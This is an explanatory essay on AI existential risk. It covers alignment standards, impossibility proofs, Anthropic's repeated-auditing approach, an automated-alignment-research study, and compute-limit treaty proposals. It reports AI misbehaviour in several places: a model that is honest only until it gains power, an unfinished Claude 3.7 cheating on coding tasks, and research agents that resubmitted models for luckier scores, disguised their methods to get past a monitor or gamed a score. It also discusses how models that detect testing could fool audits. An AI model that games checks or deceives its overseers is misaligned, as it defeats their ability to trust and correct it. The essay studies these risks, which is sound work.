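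Thorstad gives more weight to an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people get richer, care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. But in that model consumption drives the risk, whereas most pessimists blame technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, when each country would rather let others pay. In the comments on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of Thorstad's argument, a reader suspected, without having checked, that the result depends mostly on how quickly safety research reduces risk. If so, the model assumes an answer to much of what people working on alignment disagree about.

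There are several replies to Thorstad. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, expects the yearly danger to approach zero within a few centuries, partly because rich and technologically advanced people could withstand any natural disaster. That reason doesn't help much here, because the pessimists think most of the danger comes from AI and engineered diseases.

A better reply is that superintelligence itself could make the world safer. Bostrom suggests that an aligned one could help countries avoid war and defend people against new biological weapons. If so, one very dangerous step might lead to a much safer world, which is the short time of perils that the pessimists need. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. That is reasonable, but his criticism therefore doesn't cover the case that matters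 most for AI. People who rely on this reply still have to explain why an aligned superintelligence would stay aligned, and what would stop somebody from building a dangerous one later.

Someone can also doubt the time of perils hypothesis and still give it a lot of weight. If they see only a one-in-ten chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, they would still value the reduction at about 16 centuries. To make that value modest, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is very unlikely, and pointing out its supporters' bad arguments is not enough.

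None of this matters much to someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today. Cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 18% would save 160 million of them on average, even if humanity died out a few centuries later. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may well be valuable, but he objects to calling the value astronomical.

### How the choice of outcome changes the verdict

Suppose a world government promises to stop anyone from building superintelligence by watching every computer and every engineer. To use invented numbers, without the surveillance there is a 20% chance that everyone dies and a 2% chance of a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. With it, the chance that everyone dies falls to 5%, but the chance of permanent tyranny rises to 20%. The proposal would cut extinction risk by three-quarters but raise the total risk of existential catastrophe from 22% to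 25%.

Carlsmith worries about a milder version of this. He supports trying hard to restrain AI development, but thinks many international schemes to do so would concentrate power. A supporter who judged those schemes only by whether they prevented extinction would overlook that problem.

According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, the researcher Andrew Critch prefers to use "existential risk" for extinction alone, because people can keep arguing about which futures are as bad as extinction, whereas the meaning of extinction is fairly clear. Even extinction has unclear cases, such as a future in which all humans have replaced themselves with digital copies of their minds. *Existential risk is badly named* argues that almost any ethical view gives people a reason to prevent extinction, but that how bad it would be for humanity to survive and stop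 developing depends on what people think humanity ought to develop into.

Critch's usage makes claims easier to compare, but ignoring the other outcomes just because they are harder to define would be a mistake. The simplest solution is to report each outcome separately, so that a reader who thinks permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction can weight it accordingly.

### Whether never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe

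The hardest outcome to classify is one in which nobody ever builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He means that everyone now alive will die of old age, disease or something else, mostly within a few decades, whereas a superintelligence might cure ageing.

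He supports this with a rough calculation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Suppose a superintelligence launched now would kill everyone with probability *x* and otherwise provide this medicine. Launching it would increase their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* would have to be below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would drop to 33%.

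Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. When he allows for this reluctance, and for the possibility that research will make a later launch safer, he recommends waiting in more cases, though usually not for very long.

The calculation also leaves out future generations, which matters because people who die of old age can leave descendants, while a superintelligence that killed everybody would leave no one to carry on. Bostrom left them out deliberately, and in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* he said he would not argue that this was the right approach. In a 2003 paper he did count them, and found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they measure different outcomes.

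A stronger argument for treating a pause as an existential catastrophe is that it might never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that a pause now would probably lead to that. AI progress currently depends on huge investment. If a pause drove investors away, the field would enter an "AI winter", with only gradual improvements in computer chips to keep it moving.

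Even if that is right about the investors, it doesn't show that the loss would be permanent. wolajacy accepts that better chips drive progress in the long run, so superintelligence would probably arrive much later. Grace doubts that people would forget about something so useful, and compares those who fear an endless halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

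Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban, but not a permanent one. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They reject the idea that people must do it now or lose the chance. On this point they are closer to wolajacy than their slogans suggest. Their main disagreement with wolajacy is over whether people could start again after a long halt.

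That depends partly on the kind of halt. Alexander describes a global pause that people could use for alignment research or for improving human intelligence, but also one that they could "fortify" so that it lasted indefinitely. If the fortifications worked too well, a later generation that had learned how to build superintelligence safely might be unable to lift the ban. Whether that would count as an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential needs superintelligence. Someone who hopes for an end to ageing and a civilisation spread across the stars may think most of it does, but someone who would be happy with another million years of ordinary human life may not. The second person could reasonably support a permanent ban, provided it also kept the other risks low enough for humanity to last that long.

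## What would count as solving the technical problem

Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) proposes a standard for a solution that starts from two goals. *Safety* means avoiding a loss of control. *Benefits* means getting access to the main good things that superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases and ending poverty. The core of the problem is that pursuing the benefits can lead to a loss of control. Carlsmith came to reject the more demanding standard he had in mind when he first read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which was learning to build AI systems that people could happily give almost unlimited power.

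Solving the problem requires reaching both goals and meeting two more conditions, creation and elicitation. *Creation* means people have built superintelligent agents, which make and carry out their own plans. *Elicitation* means people can safely get those agents to use their most valuable abilities, so that an agent does a task about as well as it would if it tried its hardest.

Some of these terms mean less than they seem to. Access to benefits only means that somebody could have them. The condition still holds if people could use a superintelligence to cure cancer but never do, or if a dictator uses it mainly for bad ends. Safety is also defined narrowly. An AI system that helps a doomsday cult kill everyone has not gone rogue if the cult built it for that purpose. People could therefore solve the alignment problem, in Carlsmith's sense, and still die out because of AI.

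### Avoiding, handling and solving the problem

People can also escape a loss of control without solving the problem. They *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and *handle* it if they build them and stay in control but cannot safely use the agents' main abilities. Carlsmith calls any outcome with both Safety and Benefits a "victory", and one with Safety alone a "costly non-failure".

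| Invented case | What happened to the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Countries enforce a ban on superintelligence and go without the cures it might have found | Avoided | Costly non-failure |
| Nobody builds superintelligence, but millions of fast AI systems slightly better than human experts find the cures | Avoided | Victory |
| A company builds a superintelligence but dares to use it only for pure mathematics, on a sealed computer | Handled | Costly non-failure |
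| A superintelligence does medical research safely whenever doctors ask it to | Solved | Victory |
| A superintelligence escapes, and AI systems end up running the world against people's wishes | Not solved | Failure |

Carlsmith hopes for victory but would accept a costly non-failure if necessary. Humanity is avoiding the problem now because nobody has built a superintelligence, so anyone who favours avoidance has to explain how it would last.

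An earlier set of notes, also called *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, adds that a superintelligence need not share human values for the problem to count as solved, as long as people can control it and get useful work out of it. The notes also don't require anyone to prove, or even know, that it is safe. This makes sense as a description of a good outcome, since a system can be safe without anyone knowing it. But a company that claims to have solved the problem is asking other people to risk their lives on that claim, so it owes them evidence of safety, which Carlsmith's definition does not require.

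### Stricter standards, and the less careful developer

Carlsmith considers five stricter standards and declines to require any of them:

| Standard | What it would take | Why he does not require it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People can safely go on to build the most powerful AI that is possible | The first safe superintelligences could do that work, or warn people that they can't |
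| Fully competitive safety | People can do this while keeping up with developers who take no care at all | Safety only has to be cheap enough for the competition that really exists |
| Permanent safety | Nobody ever loses control of AI | It means trying to control the future too tightly |
| Near-term safety | Nobody loses control in, say, the first few decades after superintelligence | Making one system safe is a different job from making the world stable, and some ways of doing the second are frightening |
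| Complete alignment | AI fully shares the values people would hold after unlimited reflection | An AI system can be safe and useful without it if, for example, people can still correct it |

Of the requirements Carlsmith leaves out, near-term safety matters most for extinction risk. Suppose a careful company launches a safe superintelligence in March, and a rival that skipped most of the checks launches a dangerous one in June. In April the careful company has met all four of Carlsmith's conditions, but by July everyone could be dead. Carlsmith acknowledges that a solution might come too late because a rogue system is already loose, because the developer with the solution has too little power compared with reckless ones, or because its method is too slow for an ongoing race.

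Even a mathematical proof that a program is safe would not cover altered copies of it. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes an argument that somebody could remove the proven safety features from a program and distribute the altered copy so widely that nobody could recall it.

Carlsmith answers that a safe superintelligence could help deal with the rivals. It could improve defences, advise governments on cooperation, and work out how to make the next generation of AI safe. Most reckless developers do not want to lose control of their own systems either, so a careful company could share its methods with them. That is a good reason to want a technical solution early, but the solution's value depends on how much time the careful company has before the rival launches, which is three months in the example.

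### Whether a solution is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the control problem has no solution. He argues that people can hope for safer AI but never for 100% safe AI, and that anything less is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake.

Yampolskiy illustrates the difficulty with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally might stop in the middle of a motorway, which is dangerous. A car that relies entirely on its own judgement might drive the passenger to the gym for the sake of their health, which means the passenger is no longer in control. Yampolskiy thinks the options in between trade one problem for the other. To show that literal obedience can never be complete, he imagines giving an AI system the order "Disobey!" Obeying that order means disobeying it, and vice versa.

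The paradox does show that no system can follow every possible order, but neither can a human employee, and an AI system that replied "I don't understand" would hurt nobody. Yampolskiy's argument depends more on his demand for certainty, which is hard to accept. A patient cares a great deal whether an operation has a 20% or a 1% chance of killing them, although neither is perfectly safe. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, makes a similar point in InternetUA's *Чи вийде ШІ з-під людського контролю* (2026) about aeroplanes, which nobody controls perfectly either. Yampolskiy himself accepts that trading some capability for some control could produce a very beneficial system with limited risk, which would delight most people who want AI to be safe.

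Other arguments for impossibility come from the theory of computation. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, set out the main one, which works by contradiction:

1. Suppose somebody writes a verifier, a program that reads the code of any AI system and always answers correctly whether the system is aligned.
2. An engineer then writes an AI system that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the system's own code.
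3. If the verifier answers "aligned", the system does something harmful. If the verifier answers "misaligned", the system behaves perfectly.
4. The verifier is wrong in both cases, so a verifier that is always right cannot exist.

This is a version of Rice's theorem, from 1953. For any yes-or-no question about what programs do, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer it correctly for all programs. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

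The theorem is true, but it applies to a verifier that must judge every possible program correctly, including programs written to fool it. A safety inspector has an easier job because she can say "I can't tell" and refuse permission, and developers can stick to designs she can check. Even Yampolskiy agrees that people can fully verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program.

Melo and his co-authors likewise argue that engineers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems if they start with parts they have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. Another option is to have a second program judge every output and replace the bad ones with something harmless. This works for any system that is certain to finish and produce an output. The first version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), warns that a language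 model may no longer be certain to finish when somebody runs it in a loop as an agent, and suggests forcing it to stop after a fixed number of steps.

The remaining difficulty is writing the judge, a program that recognises every harmful output. If no expert can tell whether a superintelligence's design for a new drug is really a poison, it is hard to see how experts would write a program that can. Melo and colleagues assume such a judge exists, and say that making alignment decidable does not solve alignment.

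Even when a check is possible in principle, it may take too long to be useful. A system whose input is 100 bits long, about a dozen letters of text, has 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Cleverer methods can avoid testing every input, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The paper accepts that some restricted systems may still be easy to verify.

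In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can tell, for every safe AI system that rewrites itself, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He agrees that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment. He argues that asking a second AI to supervise doesn't help, because a supervisor able to check a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need checking too.

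Again, the proof rules out a method that works for everything, but a developer could still forbid any change that did not come with its own proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita responds that a system which can no longer change freely is no longer general. It isn't obvious, though, that a superintelligence would have to rewrite itself without limits to be useful. In practice, a safety certificate covers only the version that somebody checked, which matters a lot if companies use each model to build the next one.

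Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* makes the most worrying argument, which doesn't depend on undecidability. It compares a model that tells people the truth with one that tells them the truth only until it gains power over humanity. No test that people can safely run would distinguish the two, so researchers would need to look inside the model or find some other reason to think that training produces the first kind.

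### Repeated auditing and retraining

If proof is out of reach, developers need a lower standard. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from the time of Claude 3.7 in 2025, proposes one for AI that is about as capable as human experts. It compares alignment to bowling with the barriers that keep a child's ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model in the usual way and stop several times to audit it with many different methods. Some auditors try to provoke bad behaviour, and others examine the model's internal workings. If they find a warning sign, the developers look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They repeat this until the model looks well aligned, or until it keeps failing in the same way and they have to change the plan. After release, they keep watching for trouble.

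One way to assess a method like this is to use the four criteria that Hubinger, then at MIRI and now at Anthropic, applied to the leading ideas of the time in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). *Outer alignment* means that people would like the result if a model pursued the objective it was trained on. The agent that put a bucket over its head to see fewer dry tomatoes failed this test because its objective was wrong. *Inner alignment* means that training produces a model that pursues that objective. Evolution failed this test when it selected people for leaving descendants and they ended up wanting sugar. *Training competitiveness* means that a developer with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing the lead. *Performance competitiveness* means that the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

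Carlsmith describes a result, whereas Hubinger's criteria are for judging a method before anyone knows how it will turn out. They also make it harder to ignore the reckless rival, since a safe method that makes a developer lose its lead fails the third test. Hubinger thought doing nothing was unacceptable for a similar reason. It would be perfectly safe in itself but would leave the danger from everyone else unchanged.

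Repeated auditing does well on competitiveness because it produces an ordinary, useful model with methods that companies mostly have already. The cost could rise a lot if each failure meant discarding an expensive stage of training, and Anthropic accepts that the plan would then work only if competitors and regulators left developers enough time.

For outer alignment, this approach is only as good as its objective. Human ratings and written principles seem to work tolerably for tasks that people can judge, but they are a weaker guide when people can't tell good work from bad. Auditing helps most with inner alignment, but its record there is mixed. Auditors found unfinished versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed the problem. But in 2020 Hubinger assessed a similar idea, in which developers inspect a trained model and start again if they find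 a problem. He thought this would probably miss a model that was actively trying to deceive the inspectors.

Repetition makes that worse, because each new attempt is another chance for a bad model to pass. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every retrained model is still dangerous and each kind of audit misses the danger 20% of the time, independently of the others. With two kinds of audit, a dangerous model passes both 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one passes in ten attempts is about one in three. With six kinds, a dangerous model passes them all about once in 15,600 attempts, and the chance that at least one passes in a hundred attempts is about 0.6%.

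That is roughly why the essay calls for half a dozen largely independent methods. Independence matters because a model that could tell when people were testing it might fool several audits at once, and the second calculation would then be far too optimistic. Anthropic suggests having researchers build deliberately misaligned models to see whether the audits catch them. If any get through, the audits need work. Catching them all would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. The essay also predicts that the approach will become unreliable once AI systems are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

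### What automated researchers can fix

Much of this work is finding a fault, trying a fix and checking whether it worked, and AI systems can now do a lot of it. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) was broader, covering ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power-seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each failure had several public tests, and Chen and colleagues picked a small open model to repair for each failure.

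Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and submitted it for scoring. It then read the other agents' results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, which they checked with tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

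The score for each test was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The combined score was the geometric mean of three to five tests, so an agent could not do well by improving on one test and neglecting the others. If a method closes 81% of the gap on one test and 1% on another, the ordinary average is 41%, but the geometric mean is only 9%.

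Anthropic's summary of the study, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also beat the untrained models on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Another 24 agents spent a week on two much bigger open models and reduced all ten failures together.

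For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception they closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals averaged 20%. Those figures favor the agents because they compare the agents' best methods with the average human one. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also had one attempt each, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts and keep the highest result, which would have been partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing what to measure and refining the most promising methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

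The agents sometimes cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had submitted the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. Others disguised what they were doing to get past the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported as successes came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

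In the test most relevant to future AI, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, using around 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8. This suggests that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least when someone has already chosen the ten things to fix.

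The study does not show that agents can deal with failures nobody has specified. The unseen tests contained new questions about familiar failures. If future models tended to weaken the safety training of their successors, and nobody had thought to test for it, the agents would have no score to improve. Some failures may also be too rare to show up in a test, or appear only during tasks that last for days. Experiments on such failures would take much longer, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where it is easier to tell what works.

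Work without a reliable score can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if AI systems doing alignment research don't sabotage it, they could produce a convincing case for a system's safety that contains a serious mistake neither people nor other AI systems spot. This would be worse than finding no solution, because people who know they have failed can decide not to build the next system. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* gives a small example, in which a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the score.

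### What laboratory researchers expect

Researchers at AI laboratories make statements about alignment that seem to contradict each other. Wen and colleagues, who include Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, say that automating their kind of research is "already practical". The bumpers essay says that, even without new breakthroughs, Anthropic could almost eliminate the risk of unknowingly giving a misaligned model of roughly human-expert ability the chance to do severe harm. Yet Hubinger, also at Anthropic, still sees no plan for superintelligence, and OpenAI's Pachocki thinks no laboratory is ready to continue at full speed for long.

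This is partly because they are talking about different systems. Wen and colleagues studied a problem with a measurable result, and the bumpers essay is about AI at roughly the level of human experts, while Hubinger is talking about superintelligence. Someone can consistently expect the audits to work on the less capable systems and have no idea what to do about superintelligence.

They still disagree about how to get from one to the other. The optimistic plan is to align AI systems of about human ability and then have them do most of the research on aligning stronger ones. The August study makes the first half of that plan more believable, since agents can already repair faults that people know how to measure. Carlsmith also puts much of his hope in this kind of help. He thinks if safe superintelligences tried their hardest and reported that they could not find a way to build stronger systems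 safely, people would have done no better alone. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the case where the AI systems wrongly say they have found a way and everyone who checks the work agrees.

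## What a law or treaty must specify

If dangerous AI arrives before a reliable way to align it, somebody has to hold development back in the meantime. Barten's treaty would halt training when AI came too close to loss of control, but it left most of the details for later. Before signing anything like it, a government would want answers to at least six questions:

1. What does it limit? This could be the computing power developers use, what their systems can do, or how much risk they take.
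2. Who has to obey? A law binds companies in one country, while a treaty binds the countries that join it.
3. When does it start to apply? It might start on a fixed date, or only after a warning sign, such as a model that can do AI research by itself.
4. How can anyone check? Inspectors need something they can see or count.
5. What happens to somebody who breaks it? The answer could be anything from a fine to an air strike.
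6. What ends it? A restriction can run until a set date, until somebody meets a condition, or until the members agree to lift it.

The answers have to fit together. A strict limit does little if inspectors can't measure compliance, and a country that complies will want to know that its rivals can't secretly break the limit.

### Computing power, capability or risk

Ideally a rule would limit risk itself, since that is what people care about. But enforcing a limit such as under 1% existential risk a month, an example used by Lifland and colleagues, requires assessors who can tell 1% from 5%, and nobody can do that yet. Capability is easier to judge, so a law could instead forbid, for example, AI that can design a pandemic virus. However, developers find out what a model can do by building and testing it, and by then the dangerous model exists. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*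 (2025) discusses both options, along with limits on computing power and "red lines", which are things nobody may build or do at all.

Computing power is a cruder measure of danger, but developers can calculate it before they start training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic in training a model. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because advanced AI requires it and governments can control where the hardware goes or build controls into the chips. Speed limits have a similar justification, since speed isn't the same as danger but a camera can measure it.

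### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that includes specific numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft is a detailed version of what the AI Futures Project calls "Plan S", a strategy of stopping AI progress outright.

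The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so enforcement doesn't depend on it. If a developer breaks the limits without permission, the members simply assume that the developer was trying to build superintelligence. The limits themselves are amounts of computing power:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
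| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs approval in advance, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Illegal, apart from special exemptions for things like medical technology |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of extra training for a model that already existed | Illegal |

The legal maximum is stricter than it may look. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the maximum by then. People could keep using those models, partly because anyone can download many of them and no government could get them all back. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

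To get approval for a medium-sized run, a developer would have to show the coalition's technical staff all of its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to agree in writing. The developer could use only training techniques on an approved list, and the technical staff could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

None of this would work if developers could train models in secret, so the draft also covers chips. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them to declared sites. To find them, they would use power records, sales records, spies and whistleblowers. After the 120 days, they would update the list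 at least every 90 days.

Some arithmetic helps explain the number 16. At full speed, 16 H100s carry out about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore finish a run that needed approval, but would struggle to finish one above the legal maximum before somebody noticed. They could also connect several small clusters, but the draft forbids that too.

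The limits would apply as soon as the agreement came into force. Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a warning sign because nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They want almost every country to take part eventually. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. Anyone who tried to build superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt the project. Specifying these terms does not show that governments would agree to them or carry them out.

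### Why a limit on computing power gets weaker

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a developer could match today's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP model with much less:

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
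|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 day |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 18 minutes |

Soon after the fourth year, anyone could legally train such a model without telling anybody. The coalition could lower its limits to keep up, and in an emergency the head of its technical body could lower them immediately for thirty days. But the limits would eventually have to cover ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

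Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, a gain that would normally take roughly two years. For this reason, their draft also restricts research on better algorithms. They admit that this is "normally a bad idea", but point out that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on their work.

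Carlsmith does a similar calculation for a rogue developer who keeps working during a pause, using an estimate that the computing power needed to catch up halves every eight months. A rogue with a tenth of the leader's computing power has to make up a factor of ten, which takes about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A rogue with a hundredth needs about four and a half years. The halving time could be anywhere between five and 14 months, so the developer with a tenth could take between about a year and a half and four years to catch up.

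These figures probably exaggerate the problem in one way, because algorithms should improve more slowly if fewer people work on them and have fewer chips for experiments. AI systems that speed up the research would have the opposite effect. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but he is much less hopeful about decades. Satellites can spot a data centre, but it is very hard to detect a small team working on algorithms in secret for another government.

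Another problem with the draft is that it is a year old. It lets people keep running existing models because those models seemed safe enough in 2025. Scher and colleagues say that once AI can do a substantial part of AI research, governments will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. By August 2026, AI agents were beating experienced researchers at repairing well-defined alignment failures. That is a narrow kind of research, but anyone who revived the draft would have to reassess what existing models can do.

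### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents its recommendation, "Plan A", as a story rather than a treaty text. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios, the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a deal in which each country first declares its computers and stops training new models, while data centres go on running the old ones. After long negotiations, training starts again under joint rules, the most unusual of which is "total research transparency". Cotra (2026) describes how radical this rule is in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Roughly, everyone can see anything that one AI researcher can see, and anyone can run the same experiments. If a government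 dislikes something in another country's research, the participating countries discuss it and may ban it.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that data centres serving customers would not have to publish what they do. It also advises against releasing the finished models, because a secret project could use them to speed up its own work, and terrorists could strip out the safeguards.

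Openness is meant to slow the race by making secrets less valuable, and other rules slow it directly. The deal forbids the rapid jump in ability that could happen if AI systems automated AI research. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* adds that governments would limit the number of new computers and robots, auction permits for them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also calls for dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders, so that no single company can use superintelligence to take power.

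A country that leaves the deal would lose the computers it built under it, so it couldn't use them to win the AI race. For example, China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move in to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its computers to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. The proposal's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

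The tools for checking compliance aren't ready yet. David (in Somerville), who says he isn't an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools could let operators run old models while proving that they weren't training new ones. Plan A needs such tools in its first stage, and a halt without them would cost far more.

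### Where the two plans disagree

| | MIRI's draft (Plan S) | AI Futures Project (Plan A) |
|---|---|---|
| What does it limit? | The size of training runs, and research on better algorithms | The speed of progress, the number of new computers and robots, and any research the members agree to ban |
| Who has to obey? | The United States and China first, then nearly every country | The United States and China, and through them the rest of the world |
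| When does it start? | As soon as the agreement comes into force | In 2029 in the story, with a temporary halt and then a controlled restart |
| How can anyone check? | Declared sites for chips, inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | Declared and monitored data centres, and research that everyone can read |
| What happens after a breach? | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | The countries destroy the computers built under the deal |
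| What ends it? | Strong evidence that people can align superintelligence, perhaps after decades | Superintelligence arrives around 2040, and people hand over control once they are certain it is aligned |

Much of the disagreement is about how long a deal can last. The AI Futures Project points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons collapsed after thirty years, and thinks that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade. The race would then resume, perhaps in a more hostile world. So while a deal lasts, the group wants to build slightly better AI systems, study them, and have them help with alignment. It accepts that Plan S would be better if the deal were stable and the better systems added little to safety, or added more danger than help.

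They also disagree about whether to publish better algorithms. Scher and colleagues consider it dangerous because a better algorithm makes every hidden chip more useful. The AI Futures Project supports publication because it removes much of the reward for racing and lets other people spot the danger. A reply quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* defends the project's model by arguing that sudden breakthroughs that work with little computing power have been rare. That may be right, but an exception would badly undermine Plan A, because if someone found a way to build superintelligence on a few hundred chips, the method would be available to everyone.

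Plan A also involves building many more computers, which would make a renewed race faster if the countries failed to destroy them. According to the summary, Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, thinks the extra data centres are worth it only if fast progress has big advantages and both the checks and the promise to destroy the computers are reliable.

Still, the plans are more similar than their names suggest. The AI Futures Project's preferred version of Plan S is to halt AI development for several years, then resume it with a better plan. MIRI's draft also allows development to resume, but under much stricter conditions.

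### Stopping and approving

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith named three "security factors" that people need to develop AI safely. *Safety progress* is the ability to make more capable AI safe. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to tell how dangerous the next step would be. *Capability restraint* is the ability to hold back or redirect development when safety requires it. These factors are useful for seeing what each plan provides.

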